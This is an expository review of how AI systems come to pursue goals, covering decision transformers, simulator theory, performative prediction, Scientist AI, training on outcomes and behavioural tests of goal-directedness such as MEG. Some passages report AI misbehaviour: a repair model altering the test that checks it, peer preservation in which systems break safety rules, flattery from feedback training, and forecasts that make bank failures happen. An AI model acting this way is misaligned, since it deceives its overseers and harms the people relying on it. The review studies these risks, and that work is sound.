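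In *Decision Transformer*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) trained a transformer, the type of network used in language models, on records of returns, states and actions. To make it act, a user enters a high return as if it were part of the record, and a program carries out the actions the network predicts. On Atari games and other tasks, this *return-conditioned policy* matched or beat leading methods for learning from fixed records.

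Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) point out in *You Can't Count on Luck* that those tasks involve little chance. In their test, one action always returns 1, while a risky action returns 1 half the time but has an average return of −2.5. If the recorded players chose these two actions equally often, a third of the records with a return of 1 come from the risky action. A policy conditioned on a return of 1 therefore takes the risky action a third of the time and averages −0.17, however many records it learns from.

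Paster and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, this kind of policy reliably achieves a goal if and only if knowing that the goal was achieved gives no further information about how chance events turned out. Their method sorts the records into groups so that knowing a record's group gives no information about luck, then conditions on the group's average return. In the lottery example, the groups average 1 and 90, so a request for 90 selects the sure payment. On a scale where 1 is the best possible average, the method raised the best score from 0.57 to 0.81 in the puzzle game 2048, and from 0.80 to 0.99 in Connect Four against an opponent that sometimes moves at random. *DT-JEPA* (2026) describes later work that conditions on future states and other features of a trajectory, but future states can also depend on luck.

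### Predicting somebody else's next move

Conditioning can also lead to bad choices when the best plan involves no luck. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win, any sequence that starts with a heart wins half the time, and every other sequence loses.

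Suppose the records come from people who choose at random. Those who start with a diamond win a quarter of the time, and those who start with a heart win half the time. A perfect predictor conditioned on winning therefore starts with a diamond in only a third of cases, as if a random player were going to make the other two moves. Yet if it does start with a diamond, it goes on to choose diamonds and always wins.

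Douglas and colleagues call this *predictor-policy incoherence*. More records of the same kind don't help, because the prediction is already correct for the people in them, but retraining the predictor on its own play does. They prove that repeating this retraining leads to an optimal policy in the limit. In the card game, the odds of starting with a diamond double with each round of retraining, from 1:2 to 1:1, then 2:1, then 4:1.

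*On Goal-Models* proposes describing goals as models of how an agent wants the world to be. A commenter on the post notes that a full solution amounts to searching the tree of possible trajectories, which can take a lot of computation. A predictor of experienced players would require less of this search, because the people in its records would usually follow a good first move with more good moves.

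### Treating one's own actions as evidence

Another difference is what an action reveals. In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) imagine two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. The records show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew beforehand.

Suppose a predictor is trained on records of an expert who knows which of two boxes contains a prize and opens that box. The predictor correctly learns that whichever box the expert opens contains the prize. If it then has to choose for itself, it picks a box at random but still predicts with certainty that the box contains the prize, when the true chance is one half. The expert's choice was evidence of the prize's location because the expert knew where it was, but the predictor chooses without that knowledge.

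*Conditioning* on an action means learning that it happened and updating on everything that could have caused it. *Intervening* means setting the action from outside, written do(a), and updating only on its effects. In this example,

P(prize | a) = 1, but P(prize | do(a)) = 1/2

Ortega and colleagues give a multi-step example with five slot machines. The best one pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert picks the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. The researchers used a model of this expert to imitate it for twenty rounds, without specifying which machine was best. When the model conditioned on its own earlier picks, it mostly repeated a wrong machine in two of three runs. When it treated its picks as interventions, it favoured the best machine by the end of all three runs.

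Conditioning was so harmful because it treats the model's own choices as if the expert had made them. When the model picks machine 3, conditioning counts that as 6-to-1 evidence for machine 3 over any other. If the machine then fails to pay, that is only 3-to-1 evidence against it. Each time the model picks machine 3 and it fails to pay, the odds that machine 3 is the best therefore double.

The same mistake can affect language models, because each token they write becomes part of their next input. Douglas and colleagues give the example of a model that guesses that someone named Maxwell wrote a research paper. In the records, people who name an author usually know who it is, so after making the guess, the model assigns a higher probability to further text about Maxwell. Ortega and colleagues call such errors *delusions*. They expect the effect to be small when the input reveals what the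 expert knew, as in the ring, where everybody can see the counter.

Correcting a delusion means working out the effect of an intervention, which requires knowing which hidden facts influenced the expert. The records may not contain those facts. If the expert is available, a trainer can let the model act and then ask the expert what they would have done at each point. Ortega and colleagues regard the problem as open when only recordings are available. According to Douglas and colleagues, another solution is to retrain the model on its own actions and their results, since its choices then no longer depend on anything it couldn't observe. Kulveit thinks the main difference between language models and active inference is that language models lack this kind of feedback loop, from their outputs through the world and back into their training.

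### The order of the terms

KL(p ‖ q) is an average over outcomes drawn from p, so swapping p and q changes what it penalises. In this example, the goal distribution puts 70% on room 3 and 30% on room 6, and the agent has only two actions. The table gives the divergences in bits.

| Where the action leads | KL(outcomes ‖ goal) | KL(goal ‖ outcomes) |
|---|---|---|
| Always room 3 | 0.51 | Infinite |
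| Room 3 in 25% of cases, room 6 in 75% | 0.62 | 0.64 |

An agent that minimises KL(outcomes ‖ goal) takes the action that always leads to room 3. If it minimises KL(goal ‖ outcomes) instead, it takes the other action, because the goal distribution gives some probability to a room that the first action never reaches. The other action reaches the favoured room only a quarter of the time.

Next-token prediction minimises the KL divergence with the distribution of human text as the first argument, so it penalises a model for giving too little probability to anything people wrote. Reinforcement learning with the usual KL penalty has the model's own output distribution as the first argument. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that this order lets a model concentrate on one good kind of answer and ignore others.

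The order in the penalty matters as well. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) writes out the reward objective with both versions. If the penalty is β · KL(π₀ ‖ π), and the base model gives every text some probability, the best policy is

π(x) = β · π₀(x) / (λ − r(x))

where λ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is not a prior multiplied by exponential evidence. In the ring, with a reward of 1 for room 6, it gives that room 71% when β = 0.5, compared with 76% under the usual penalty. When β = 0.1, it gives 93% instead of 99.99%.

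*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) compared both orders while training a small language model on mathematics. The usual order worked better, probably because the reverse kept the model's answers more varied than is useful for mathematical problems.

### How much of the identity survives

Steering and inference share a formalism, so methods for computing posteriors can also solve planning problems. One formula covers everything from copying the records to pursuing a reward. In a deterministic world, choosing actions is the same as computing a posterior, given a suitable prior and the right order of terms.

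The formula doesn't determine where the goal comes from. In ordinary inference, we condition on evidence that somebody has observed. A planner conditions on the counter reaching room 6, which nobody has observed. A designer supplied that condition, as evolution supplies the fixed expectation of body temperature. The planner can condition on an unlikely success without making the mistake a statistician makes by conditioning on a false report.

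It also doesn't determine how sharply the system should pursue the goal. Two statisticians who share a prior, the evidence and an account of how the evidence arose must reach the same posterior, whereas the value of β is a choice. Halving β from 0.5 to 0.25 has the same effect as doubling every reward. The ranking of outcomes stays the same, but the probability of room 6 rises from 76% to 96%.

The system also has to treat its own actions as interventions, and it must not change the odds it assigns to chance events. A predictor of other people's behaviour doesn't need to do either, because it can treat their actions as evidence and their luck as part of the data.

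Korbak and colleagues describe penalised reinforcement learning as inference, but the posterior in the equation can equally be seen as the result of maximising a reward. Describing a language model as "only doing inference" therefore doesn't settle whether it steers. With β = 0.1, a counter that follows the posterior in the ring goes to room 6 in 9,999 trips out of 10,000.

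## What next-token training rewards, and what training on outcomes adds

Whether a trained model steers depends partly on what its training rewarded. In next-token training, an algorithm compares the model's probabilities with a text that somebody has already written. Training lowers a number called the *loss*:

L = −log₂ m(x₀) − log₂ m(x₁ | x₀) − … − log₂ m(xₙ | x₀, …, xₙ₋₁)

Here m is the probability the model gave to the token that comes next in the text. The earlier tokens in each term also come from the text, so the model's output at one position can't change what it has to predict at the next. This training doesn't sample tokens from the model, so the model's output has no consequences for the loss to measure.

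### A text that does not change

In a hypothetical collection of texts, half continue with a famous quotation and half with a random number. The first token shows which it is, after which the quotation adds no loss and the number adds 5 bits. A writer rewarded for being predictable would always choose the quotation. But a model that gives the quotation a probability of 99% has an average loss of 5.83 bits, compared with 3.5 bits for a model that gives it 50%, because half of the texts contain the number whatever the model predicts. If the model instead wrote the text and was scored on how well it predicted its own words, it could bring its loss to zero by always writing the quotation.

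Better prediction can also require actions that a base model never takes. A person trying to guess a stranger's password from a scrambled version could offer the stranger five dollars for the answer. A base model has to output its probabilities immediately, and next-token training never rewards it for doing anything else first.

The model may still have to account for later text. Predicting the next word of a sentence can require working out how the sentence will continue. Later positions can also use some of the network's internal results from earlier ones, so training rewards early computations that improve later predictions. But neither effect rewards the model for changing the text.

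### Simulators and their characters

Many researchers conclude that a base model can simulate agents without being one. They call the model a *simulator* and compare it to the laws of physics, which govern a person with plans and a falling rock alike without sharing anyone's aims. The text is what changes in the simulation, as a program adds one sampled token at a time. The claim is not that the network contains a working replica of the world that it runs forward in time.

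The *prediction orthogonality thesis* is the claim that a predictor can simulate agents with any goal, and with any level of skill up to its own. *Conditioning Predictive Models* treats it as basically right. A base model will continue a speech for a law or a speech against it, and it may make a villain's plan fail in a story because such plans usually do. Next-token training doesn't reward a model for making its text easier to predict, trying to improve itself or resisting being switched off, though one would expect all three from an agent that valued accurate predictions.

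*Conditioning Predictive Models* compares the procedure that collected the training text to a camera pointed at the world. In this comparison, a prompt is something the camera has seen, and the model infers what kind of world would have produced it. When the researchers gave GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it wrote that there was no single solution, but when they presented the title as that of a technical report from ARC, an AI safety organisation, it wrote as though it had one. This suggests that the model was predicting a kind of document, although GPT-3.5 had already received further training, which makes the example harder to interpret.

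A simulated agent can still have real effects, because a program that carries out the agent's predicted actions will, together with the model, steer towards the agent's goal. It also becomes harder to control which agent the model simulates as requests become more ambitious. Suppose a model initially assigns a human author 99 times the probability of an AI author. If a human would produce a certain brilliant proof with probability one in a million, and an AI with probability one in a thousand, then the probability of an AI author given the proof is 91%. That AI might have dangerous goals. *Conditioning Predictive Models* therefore advises against asking for more than the model can produce, since this adds risk without improving the answer.

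### Does predicting a planner require planning?

Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argues that predicting human text can be much harder than writing it, and can require more than human abilities. A writer can multiply 53 by 61 and write "3233 = 53 × 61", but a model that has seen only "3233 =" must factor the number to predict the rest. Text also includes experimental results that nobody could have guessed, and sentences that writers spent hours revising but the model has to predict quickly. Predicting people's mistakes can take more knowledge than making them. Yudkowsky concludes that the training task is harder than being human, and different from it, so it would be surprising if models solved it by thinking as people do.

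This argument is about how difficult prediction is, and connecting it to planning takes another step. To give a high probability to a chess master's winning move, a model has to find that move, which may require looking ahead. A model that predicts purposeful authors well enough may therefore have to reproduce some of their planning. It can do so without sharing their purposes, just as the searching predictor in the ring works out routes to both rooms without aiming for either. But the model would already have a planning ability that later training could put to another use.

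Commenters on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* mostly accepted that next-token training keeps rewarding improvement beyond human ability. Some rejected the comparison between predicting text and being human, arguing that people can always get better at being human. Another pointed out that knowing the prediction task isn't enough to tell what kind of system the training produces, so the argument doesn't rule out simulators. The same commenter thought the debate about models trained only on human text no longer had much practical importance, because developers now add synthetic data and other kinds of training.

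*Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* argues that calling an AI a next-token predictor confuses levels of description, since at one level people are also predictors of what they will sense next. This is a good reason not to conclude that a predictor can't have aims. But people's actions change what they sense next, and Kulveit thinks language models lack this feedback loop. *Why Simulator AIs Want to Be Active Inference AIs* matches terms from simulator theory and active inference, pairing the simulator with the brain's generative model and predictive loss with the minimisation of prediction error. The match is closest when a model's outputs affect what it learns from.

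### Predictions that make themselves true

A forecast can change the event it describes. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of election forecasts that influence the result. It calls this *performative prediction*, citing Perdomo and colleagues (2020).

A bank might have a 10% chance of failing as long as its customers stay calm. If a published forecast puts the chance above 50%, the customers withdraw their money and the chance rises to 95%. Forecasts of 10% and 95% would therefore both be accurate once published. The 95% forecast would have a lower average loss, 0.29 bits compared with 0.47, because the outcome would be more predictable.

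Whether training favours the second forecast depends on how developers use the results. Training on records from before anybody published the model's forecasts does not favour it. If developers retrain the model on what happened after each forecast, it stays at 10% if it starts there, but moves to 95% if it starts at 60%. This process does not compare the two outcomes. But if developers run many models, each with its own bank, and keep the ones with the lowest loss, they will select those that cause failures.

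In 2020, David Krueger and colleagues showed a related effect in simple learners trained to maximize only their immediate reward. The learners played a game in which accepting less now would increase the next reward. When an outer procedure repeatedly copied the most successful learners, some began to make this sacrifice. Moving the learners between copies of the game reduced the effect, because they no longer benefited from their own sacrifices.

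A model trained on old records might also develop such behaviour by chance. *Conditioning Predictive Models* points out that the records contain no cases where the model's prediction affected the outcome, and none where it should have but didn't. Training therefore doesn't determine whether the model takes its own influence into account. A model that does might favour outcomes that are easy to predict, which are not generally good. People would refuse to act on some harmful forecasts, but not all. For example, someone who reads that a share price will fall does better to sell, even though everybody would prefer the price to rise.

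One remedy is to ask the model what would happen if nobody read its prediction. People could commit to ignoring the output whenever a random number generator gives a certain result, then ask the model to assume that result. *Conditioning Predictive Models* gives a generally pessimistic assessment of this approach, because other AI systems might still anticipate the prediction and act on it. It suggests asking the model about a world without powerful AI.

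### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues propose *Scientist AI*, a powerful predictor that has no goals. One part generates theories that explain the data, and another uses them to calculate probabilities. The system would treat a sentence in its training data as evidence that somebody wrote it, not as a fact or as something to imitate. It could then estimate separately whether the sentence is true and why its author wrote it.

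The training objective would be fixed in advance and independent of events in the world. The system would start each question with no memory of earlier ones. Bengio and colleagues also expect a preference for simple theories to work against hidden goals, since ten extra bits of description make a theory 1,024 times less probable. This protection may be weaker than it looks, because the system needs detailed descriptions of agents anyway to predict people, and referring to one of them might take only a few more bits. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this threat needs more research.

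Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) formalise the proposal in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They require training to be *consequence-invariant*, meaning that the effects of releasing a prediction never influence which predictor the training selects. They prove that, under certain assumptions, such training is unlikely to produce a predictor that causes serious harm through hidden goals. They argue partly that a dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. If this took 30 independent errors, each with a one-in-ten chance, the combined chance would be 10⁻³⁰, but it would rise to one in ten if a single misconception could cause them all. The result therefore depends on how rare coordinated errors are at the start of training, and on how much training might accidentally favour them.

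The theorem doesn't cover deliberate misuse or harm from honest mistakes. It also measures risk by the probabilities one should hold given the data, so it can't protect against a danger the data don't reveal. The paper sets requirements for the step that separates facts from claims, but doesn't provide an algorithm for it.

The predictor could still be part of an agent. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), a separate program proposes installing a software patch, and the predictor estimates the likely consequences. The whole system would steer, but its goals would be in code that people can inspect, and a guardrail could block actions whose predicted risk is too high.

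### Scoring a whole course of action

In training on outcomes, the model writes a text and something then scores the result. If R(x) is the reward for a whole text x, a standard algorithm changes the model's parameters in the direction

∇E[R] = E[ R(x) · Σ ∇ log π(xₜ | x₀, …, xₜ₋₁) ]

where ∇ gives the direction in which a quantity increases fastest. The single score R(x) multiplies the term for every token. A success at the end therefore makes the earlier steps more probable too, even those with no value of their own.

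Suppose that a model repairs software, and that in 10% of attempts it begins by reproducing the fault. Those attempts succeed 90% of the time, and the others succeed 20% of the time. If developers repeatedly train the model on its successful attempts, the share of attempts that begin by reproducing the fault rises from 10% to 33%, then 69%, 91% and 98%, even though nobody has labeled that step as useful.

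The same process rewards methods that nobody intended. Suppose one attempt in a thousand alters the test that checks the repair, and those attempts always pass. Altering the test is at first a hundred times less common than reproducing the fault, but it succeeds slightly more often, so after 44 rounds it is more common. When a task has more steps before it is scored, there are more ways to earn the reward, and developers are less likely to have thought of them all.

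Researchers use *instrumentality* for the degree to which a system takes steps it doesn't value in themselves to reach a later goal. Training encourages instrumentality when there is a gap between an action and its score. Reinforcement learning doesn't encourage it without that gap. A developer could use reinforcement learning to train an ordinary next-token predictor by rewarding each prediction immediately, and should get much the same model, though less efficiently. A task that ends in a single prediction can also reward long plans if the model must first explore a building, collect clues and get past a guard.

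A long gap also makes learning harder. A commenter on *On Goal-Models* reports that reinforcement learning works mostly when the best move is the same whether later moves are random or optimal. Another suspects this is because most algorithms begin by exploring at random. In the card game from the previous section, training that begins from random play would at first favour opening with a heart, although playing three diamonds always wins. Starting from a base model that predicts competent players can help.

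### New abilities or better odds

Training on outcomes could teach a model to do new things or make it more reliable at things it could already do. One test is to give the model k attempts at each problem. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

For example, a base model might solve one kind of problem in 10% of attempts and another, equally common kind in 2%. After training, it might solve the first kind in 80% of attempts but never solve the second.

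| Attempts per problem | Base model solves | Trained model solves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 40% |
| 10 | 42% | 50% |
| 100 | 93% | 50% |

In 2025, Yue and colleagues compared base models with versions trained further on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. The trained versions did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models solved more problems when given many attempts. Six training algorithms gave similar results. Yue and colleagues concluded that current training mainly made the models better at finding solutions the base model could already produce. Training a model on a stronger model's solutions, by contrast, could extend the range of problems it can solve.

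With enough attempts, a model can also guess the right answer. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, a thousand random guesses have a 63% chance of including it. Yue and colleagues partly addressed this by reading some of the base models' solutions to hard problems, and they found valid reasoning.

Liu and colleagues at the chip company Nvidia replied later in 2025 that earlier experiments had stopped training too soon. They trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on a wider range of tasks, using a KL penalty and occasionally resetting the penalty's reference model. The trained model solved some problems that the base model failed in every attempt. It improved most on tasks where the base model was weak, and little on some where the base model was already strong. The two results are compatible because Yue and colleagues had tested shorter training on a narrower range of tasks.

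On long tasks, it matters less whether training adds new abilities or only improves the odds of success. If a task has 20 steps and a model gets each one right 70% of the time, it completes the task in 0.08% of attempts. Raising the success rate per step to 98% raises the overall rate to 67%. The base model could already do each step, but in practice only the trained model can complete the task. Training directly on the whole task would start slowly, because more than nine out of ten batches of 64 attempts would contain no success. Developers can avoid this by starting with shorter tasks.

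### Assistants as selected characters

If a base model can simulate many characters, further training may turn it into an assistant largely by selecting one of them. This *persona* account fits the previous section's result that training on reward with a KL penalty reweights the base model's distribution. *Conditioning Predictive Models* considers it plausible that many models remain predictors after further training, but is less sure of this for reinforcement learning from human judgements.

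Selecting a character for one trait can also bring in its other traits. Suppose that a base model assigns a 95% probability to a helpful programmer and 5% to a saboteur, and that a saboteur is ten times as likely as a helpful programmer to insert a hidden security flaw. After three examples with such flaws, the probability of a saboteur is 98%. The model should then also assign a higher probability to malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming.

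Betley and colleagues found something similar in 2025. After they trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user, it sometimes gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. This effect largely disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The code was the same, but a helpful programmer would have written it for a class. The persona account explains this difference better than the idea that the model simply learned to write bad code.

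*AI Safety* proposes a similar explanation for *peer preservation*, where an AI system breaks safety rules to protect other AI systems. Protecting them doesn't appear to help with the user's task, so the model may be imitating human drives that it learned from text. Training on outcomes could produce other faults. Bengio and colleagues argue that training on people's judgements rewards answers for their effect on those people, which encourages flattery. A fault that comes from imitation should also appear in the base model under suitable prompts, while one that comes from outcome training should become more common as that training continues.

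The persona account may become less accurate as training on outcomes continues. A model rewarded for winning at chess can at first improve by predicting a grandmaster's moves instead of an average player's. Once it does so reliably, it can improve further only by finding winning moves the grandmaster would not play. From then on, the character it started from becomes a poorer guide to what it will do.

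## Behavioural tests: changing the goal or the environment

A model's training gives only indirect evidence about whether it pursues results. A more direct test is to change the goal or the environment and watch what the model does. Psychologists have long used such tests on animals.

In 1981, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for one kind of food pellet, and gave them another kind regardless of what they did. They then made some rats ill after they ate the pellets they had worked for, and others ill after they ate the free ones. When the rats were given the lever again, pressing it no longer delivered any food. The rats that had come to dislike the pellets they had worked for pressed less than the others.

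Psychologists call this design *outcome devaluation*. Experimenters must withhold the food during the test, because otherwise the rats could learn by trial that pressing now leads to something unpleasant. Without the food, they have to combine what they know about the lever with what they have since learned about the pellets. By this test, an action is goal-directed if it drops off at once and a habit if it continues as before. Adams found in 1982 that rats cut back if they had earned 100 pellets in training but kept pressing if they had earned 500. The effect of practice is less clear in people. In 2018, Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five failed attempts to create habits through extra training.

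The trained policy in the ring is a habit in this sense. It keeps sending the counter to room 3 after that room loses its value, because its table doesn't record why the counter should go there.

### The two-step task

Devaluation tests an animal once, after training. In 2011, Nathaniel Daw and colleagues published a task that can distinguish habit from planning throughout learning. A participant chooses between A and B. Choosing A leads to place X 70% of the time and to place Y 30% of the time, while B has the opposite odds. In each place, the participant makes another choice, which may win money. The chances of winning drift slowly, so participants have to keep learning.

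Suppose a participant chooses A, which rarely leads to Y, but reaches Y this time and wins. A learner that repeats rewarded choices now prefers A, while a planner that knows the odds prefers B, because B is more likely to lead back to Y.

| What happened after choosing A | Learner that repeats rewarded choices | Planner that knows the odds |
|---|---|---|
| Usual place (X), win | Prefers A | Prefers A |
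| Unusual place (Y), win | Prefers A | Prefers B |
| Usual place (X), no win | Prefers B | Prefers B |
| Unusual place (Y), no win | Prefers B | Prefers A |

The 17 participants showed a mixture of the two patterns. Winning made them more likely to repeat their first choice, as expected from habit, but this effect was weaker after an unusual transition, as expected from planning. The balance varied from person to person.

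A system can produce the planner's pattern without planning. Thomas Akam, Rui Costa and Peter Dayan pointed out in 2015 that a learner could learn rules such as "if the last win was in Y, choose B" by trial and error. In 2018, Jane Wang and colleagues took a neural network that had a memory and trained it on many versions of the task, using an algorithm that only reinforces rewarded actions. With its parameters frozen, the network still behaved like a planner, because its memory of recent trials changed what it did next. A trained policy can therefore adapt to new consequences without retraining.

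In a 2023 paper, Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz gave GPT-3 the two-step task and found signs of the planner's pattern. The result is hard to interpret, because GPT-3 could have learned the same kind of rule. The task was also well known by then, so GPT-3's training text may have described the task and how people play it.

### Removing a move

Flint's criterion tests whether a system recovers after a disturbance. Removing one of the system's actions tests whether it can reach the same result another way. Suppose a shift of 6 is no longer possible in the ring. The trained policy uses that shift only in room 5, so it gets stuck there but still succeeds from the other seven rooms. A planner with the corrected map makes two moves instead, for example a shift of 2 to room 7 and then a shift of 4 to room 3.

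Replacing the missing move with one of the other seven at random works almost as well here. The counter soon leaves room 5, and the policy's next move takes it to room 3. This takes 2.17 moves on average, compared with two for the planner.

The test is more revealing when random moves rarely help. On a Rubik's cube, three anticlockwise quarter turns of a face have the same effect as one clockwise turn. If the tester forbids clockwise turns of one face, a system that understands the cube should still solve it, with at most three times as many quarter turns. If a previously reliable system gets stuck, it probably relied on memorised sequences more than its success suggested.

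### Agents and devices

The philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested treating a system as if it had beliefs and desires whenever this helps to predict what it does, an approach he called the *intentional stance*. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this into a calculation. A *device* hypothesis describes a system directly, as a mapping from inputs to outputs. An *agent* hypothesis describes it by a goal and assumes that it usually takes the best action for that goal. If the two start out equally likely, then

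P(agent | behaviour) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device)

where M_agent and M_device are the probabilities that the two kinds of hypothesis give to the observed behaviour, averaged over all goals and all mappings.

Suppose we watch one trip from each of the eight rooms, and every trip ends in room 3. A device could make any of eight moves from each room, so the probability of this behaviour under the device hypothesis is 1/8⁸, or one in 16.8 million. Under the agent hypothesis, all eight goals are equally likely at first and the error rate is unknown. The probability that the goal is room 3 is 1/8, and the probability of eight faultless moves is 1/9, which multiply to 1/72. The odds are therefore about 233,000 to 1 in favour of an agent. If a system instead shifts the counter by 3 from every room, two trips from each room give odds of 490 to 1 in favour of a device.

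The trained policy gets the same score as the planner, since only behaviour counts. Orseau and colleagues accept this, noting that AlphaGo's policy network plays well without any search, and that "it wants to win at the game of go" describes the network far more briefly than a list of its weights does. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating if the temperature is too low" is about as simple as "keep the temperature near the setting".

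The odds also depend on which devices the observer considers. If a device can be any computer program, one possible device is a planner with its goal written into the code. The agent hypothesis can then shorten the description by at most the length of the planning program. Orseau and colleagues therefore also consider a prior that penalises slow programs. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) notes that they tested their method only in small grid worlds.

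Kenton and colleagues object that this approach can't handle very simple choices, and a single trip to room 3 does leave the odds in the ring exactly even. They also object that it uses only a system's actual behaviour, so it could classify the rock that happens to fit a pipe as an agent.

### Adapting to new consequences

Kenton and colleagues instead test whether a system adapts when a standing feature of its environment changes. In their example of the mouse on ice, that feature could be how slippery the ice is.

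If the ice makes the mouse slip to the opposite side three times in four, going left usually takes it to the right, where the cheese usually is. A mouse that learns this and switches to going left is choosing its direction based on where it will end up. To find out whether it cares about the place or the cheese, the experimenter could put cheese on both sides. A mouse that wants only cheese would then have no reason to adjust to the ice. Like devaluation, this removes the reason for an action but leaves the action available.

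*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) raises two problems with this approach. It gives a yes-or-no answer, although systems can be more or less goal-directed. It also requires the observer to label some variables as standing features of the environment. The same situation can be described with or without these labels, and the algorithm finds an agent only if they are present.

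### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues measure how much better we can predict a system's actions if we assume that it pursues a given goal. For each level of success at that goal, they take the policy that is otherwise as random as possible. For a single decision, this policy has the form

π_β(a | s) ∝ exp(β · E[u | a, s])

where u is the utility and β sets how strongly the policy favours better actions. *Maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG) is the score of the best-fitting policy of this kind:

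MEG(π) = max_β E_π[ Σ ( log₂ π_β(a | s) − log₂(1/k) ) ]

Here k is the number of available actions and the sum covers all decisions. The second term subtracts the score of a random guess, so a random policy has a MEG of zero. The highest possible score is log₂ k bits per decision.

MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a mouse that can see whether the cheese is on the left or the right, and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best-fitting policy also goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The mouse scores 0.28 bits, whereas a mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 1 bit. (They use natural logarithms, which give 0.19 and 0.69.)

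In the ring, we can calculate the score for the goal of reaching room 3, for the goal of reaching room 6, and for whichever ranking of the rooms fits best.

| System | Goal is room 3 | Goal is room 6 | Best-fitting goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner or trained policy that always reaches room 3 | 3 bits | 0.19 | 3 |
| Sampled predictor | 1.28 | 0.15 | 2.12 |
| Random moves | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The sampled predictor looks quite goal-directed if we allow a goal that ranks room 3 a little above room 6 and both far above the rest. Oddly, in the column for room 6, a system that never goes there scores slightly higher than the predictor, which goes there in 30% of cases, because reliably avoiding a room also makes behaviour more predictable. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give a negative score to any system that does worse than chance.

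Unlike Wentworth's code lengths, MEG doesn't change if all utilities double, because halving β gives the same policy. MEG is also zero for any goal that the system can't affect. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system's actions can influence next week's state only through tomorrow's, its MEG for tomorrow's state is at least as high as its MEG for next week's. Evidence of a distant goal should therefore appear early in a long task.

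"Measuring Goal-Directedness" tests MEG on a small grid where an agent has to reach a goal next to a cliff while wind sometimes blows it off course. As the goal was widened from one square to four, the optimal policy's score for that goal fell from 37.8 to 18.9 in natural-log units, because reaching a larger target is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to reach it. The score for the best-fitting goal stayed between about 32 and 35, because the agent still went to the nearest goal squares and its behaviour therefore also fitted a narrower goal. With the one-square goal, this second score was 34.3, although a complete search would have found at least the 37.8 scored by the stated goal. The search algorithm can stop early, so it gives only a lower bound.

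The choice of variables strongly affects the result. Any deterministic policy gets the maximum score if its goal can be to perform exactly the actions it performs. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say that measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards its own text would be uninformative. The measurement needs a variable that the text affects, such as whether a program passes its tests. MEG also describes behaviour only in the situations that the observer has sampled. Measuring it again after changing the goal or the environment can address this. If the goal moves to room 6, a planner that receives the new goal scores 3 bits for that room, while the trained policy scores only 0.19.

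### Whether language models use the abilities they have

A system that fails to reach a goal may not be trying, or it may not be able to. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate these explanations by comparing a model's result with the best result its abilities would allow:

GD = (R − R_random) / (R_able − R_random)

R is the model's average result, R_random is the result of random actions, and R_able is the result the model would get if it fully used its abilities. For example, suppose random actions produce a 15 cm tower and a model is able to build a 17 cm one. If it builds a 16.5 cm tower, it scores 0.75. A weaker model that can build only a 16 cm tower, and does, scores 1 even though its tower is shorter.

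The models worked with three to five blocks in a simulated environment. In one task, they had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. They could measure each block as often as they liked, but each measurement had a typical error of 10%. In another, they knew the heights and had to divide the blocks into two towers as equal in height as possible. In a third, they had to build those towers while 20% of their actions were replaced with random ones and irrelevant Wikipedia text sometimes interrupted them. The last task combined all these demands.

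To estimate R_able, Everitt and colleagues tested each model on the separate parts of each task. For the tallest tower, they measured how accurately the model estimated the height of one block when that was the whole task. They then simulated a builder that made errors of the same size and always chose the two blocks with the greatest estimated heights.

The tests covered eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with 30 runs per model for each combination of task and number of blocks. No model clearly made full use of its abilities on the tasks that required measuring. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and the uncertainty was too large to rule out a full score for them. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only one step in a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it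 should probably measure them again, and then built poorly matched towers without doing so.

GPT-4 and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building specified towers but did no better than other models when they also had to choose the arrangement, so the score didn't simply track ability. The models ranked similarly across the four tasks, and their ranking roughly matched how often they rebuilt a tower that kept falling down. The length of the conversation didn't explain most of the shortfall, because the Gemini models usually did better when Everitt and colleagues took them through the same steps one by one in a single conversation than when they had to organise the steps themselves.

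Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. Even with encouragement, its results remained well below R_able.

Low scores could have other causes. Developers may have trained the models to finish quickly, which conflicts with taking many measurements. A model could also be good at every part of a task but bad at planning how to combine them. Everitt and colleagues read the transcripts and found that the models nearly always had the right general approach, although they needed a hint that their first arrangement might not be the best. The study left out models trained to reason at length, because those models often invented the environment's replies, so its scores are weak evidence about the systems of late 2026.

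### Mazes, useless keys and internal maps

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* combines changes to the environment with measurements inside the model. GPT-OSS-20B, a model whose weights OpenAI has published, moved one square at a time through mazes drawn as text. It could see the whole of each maze, which measured between 7 × 7 and 15 × 15 squares.

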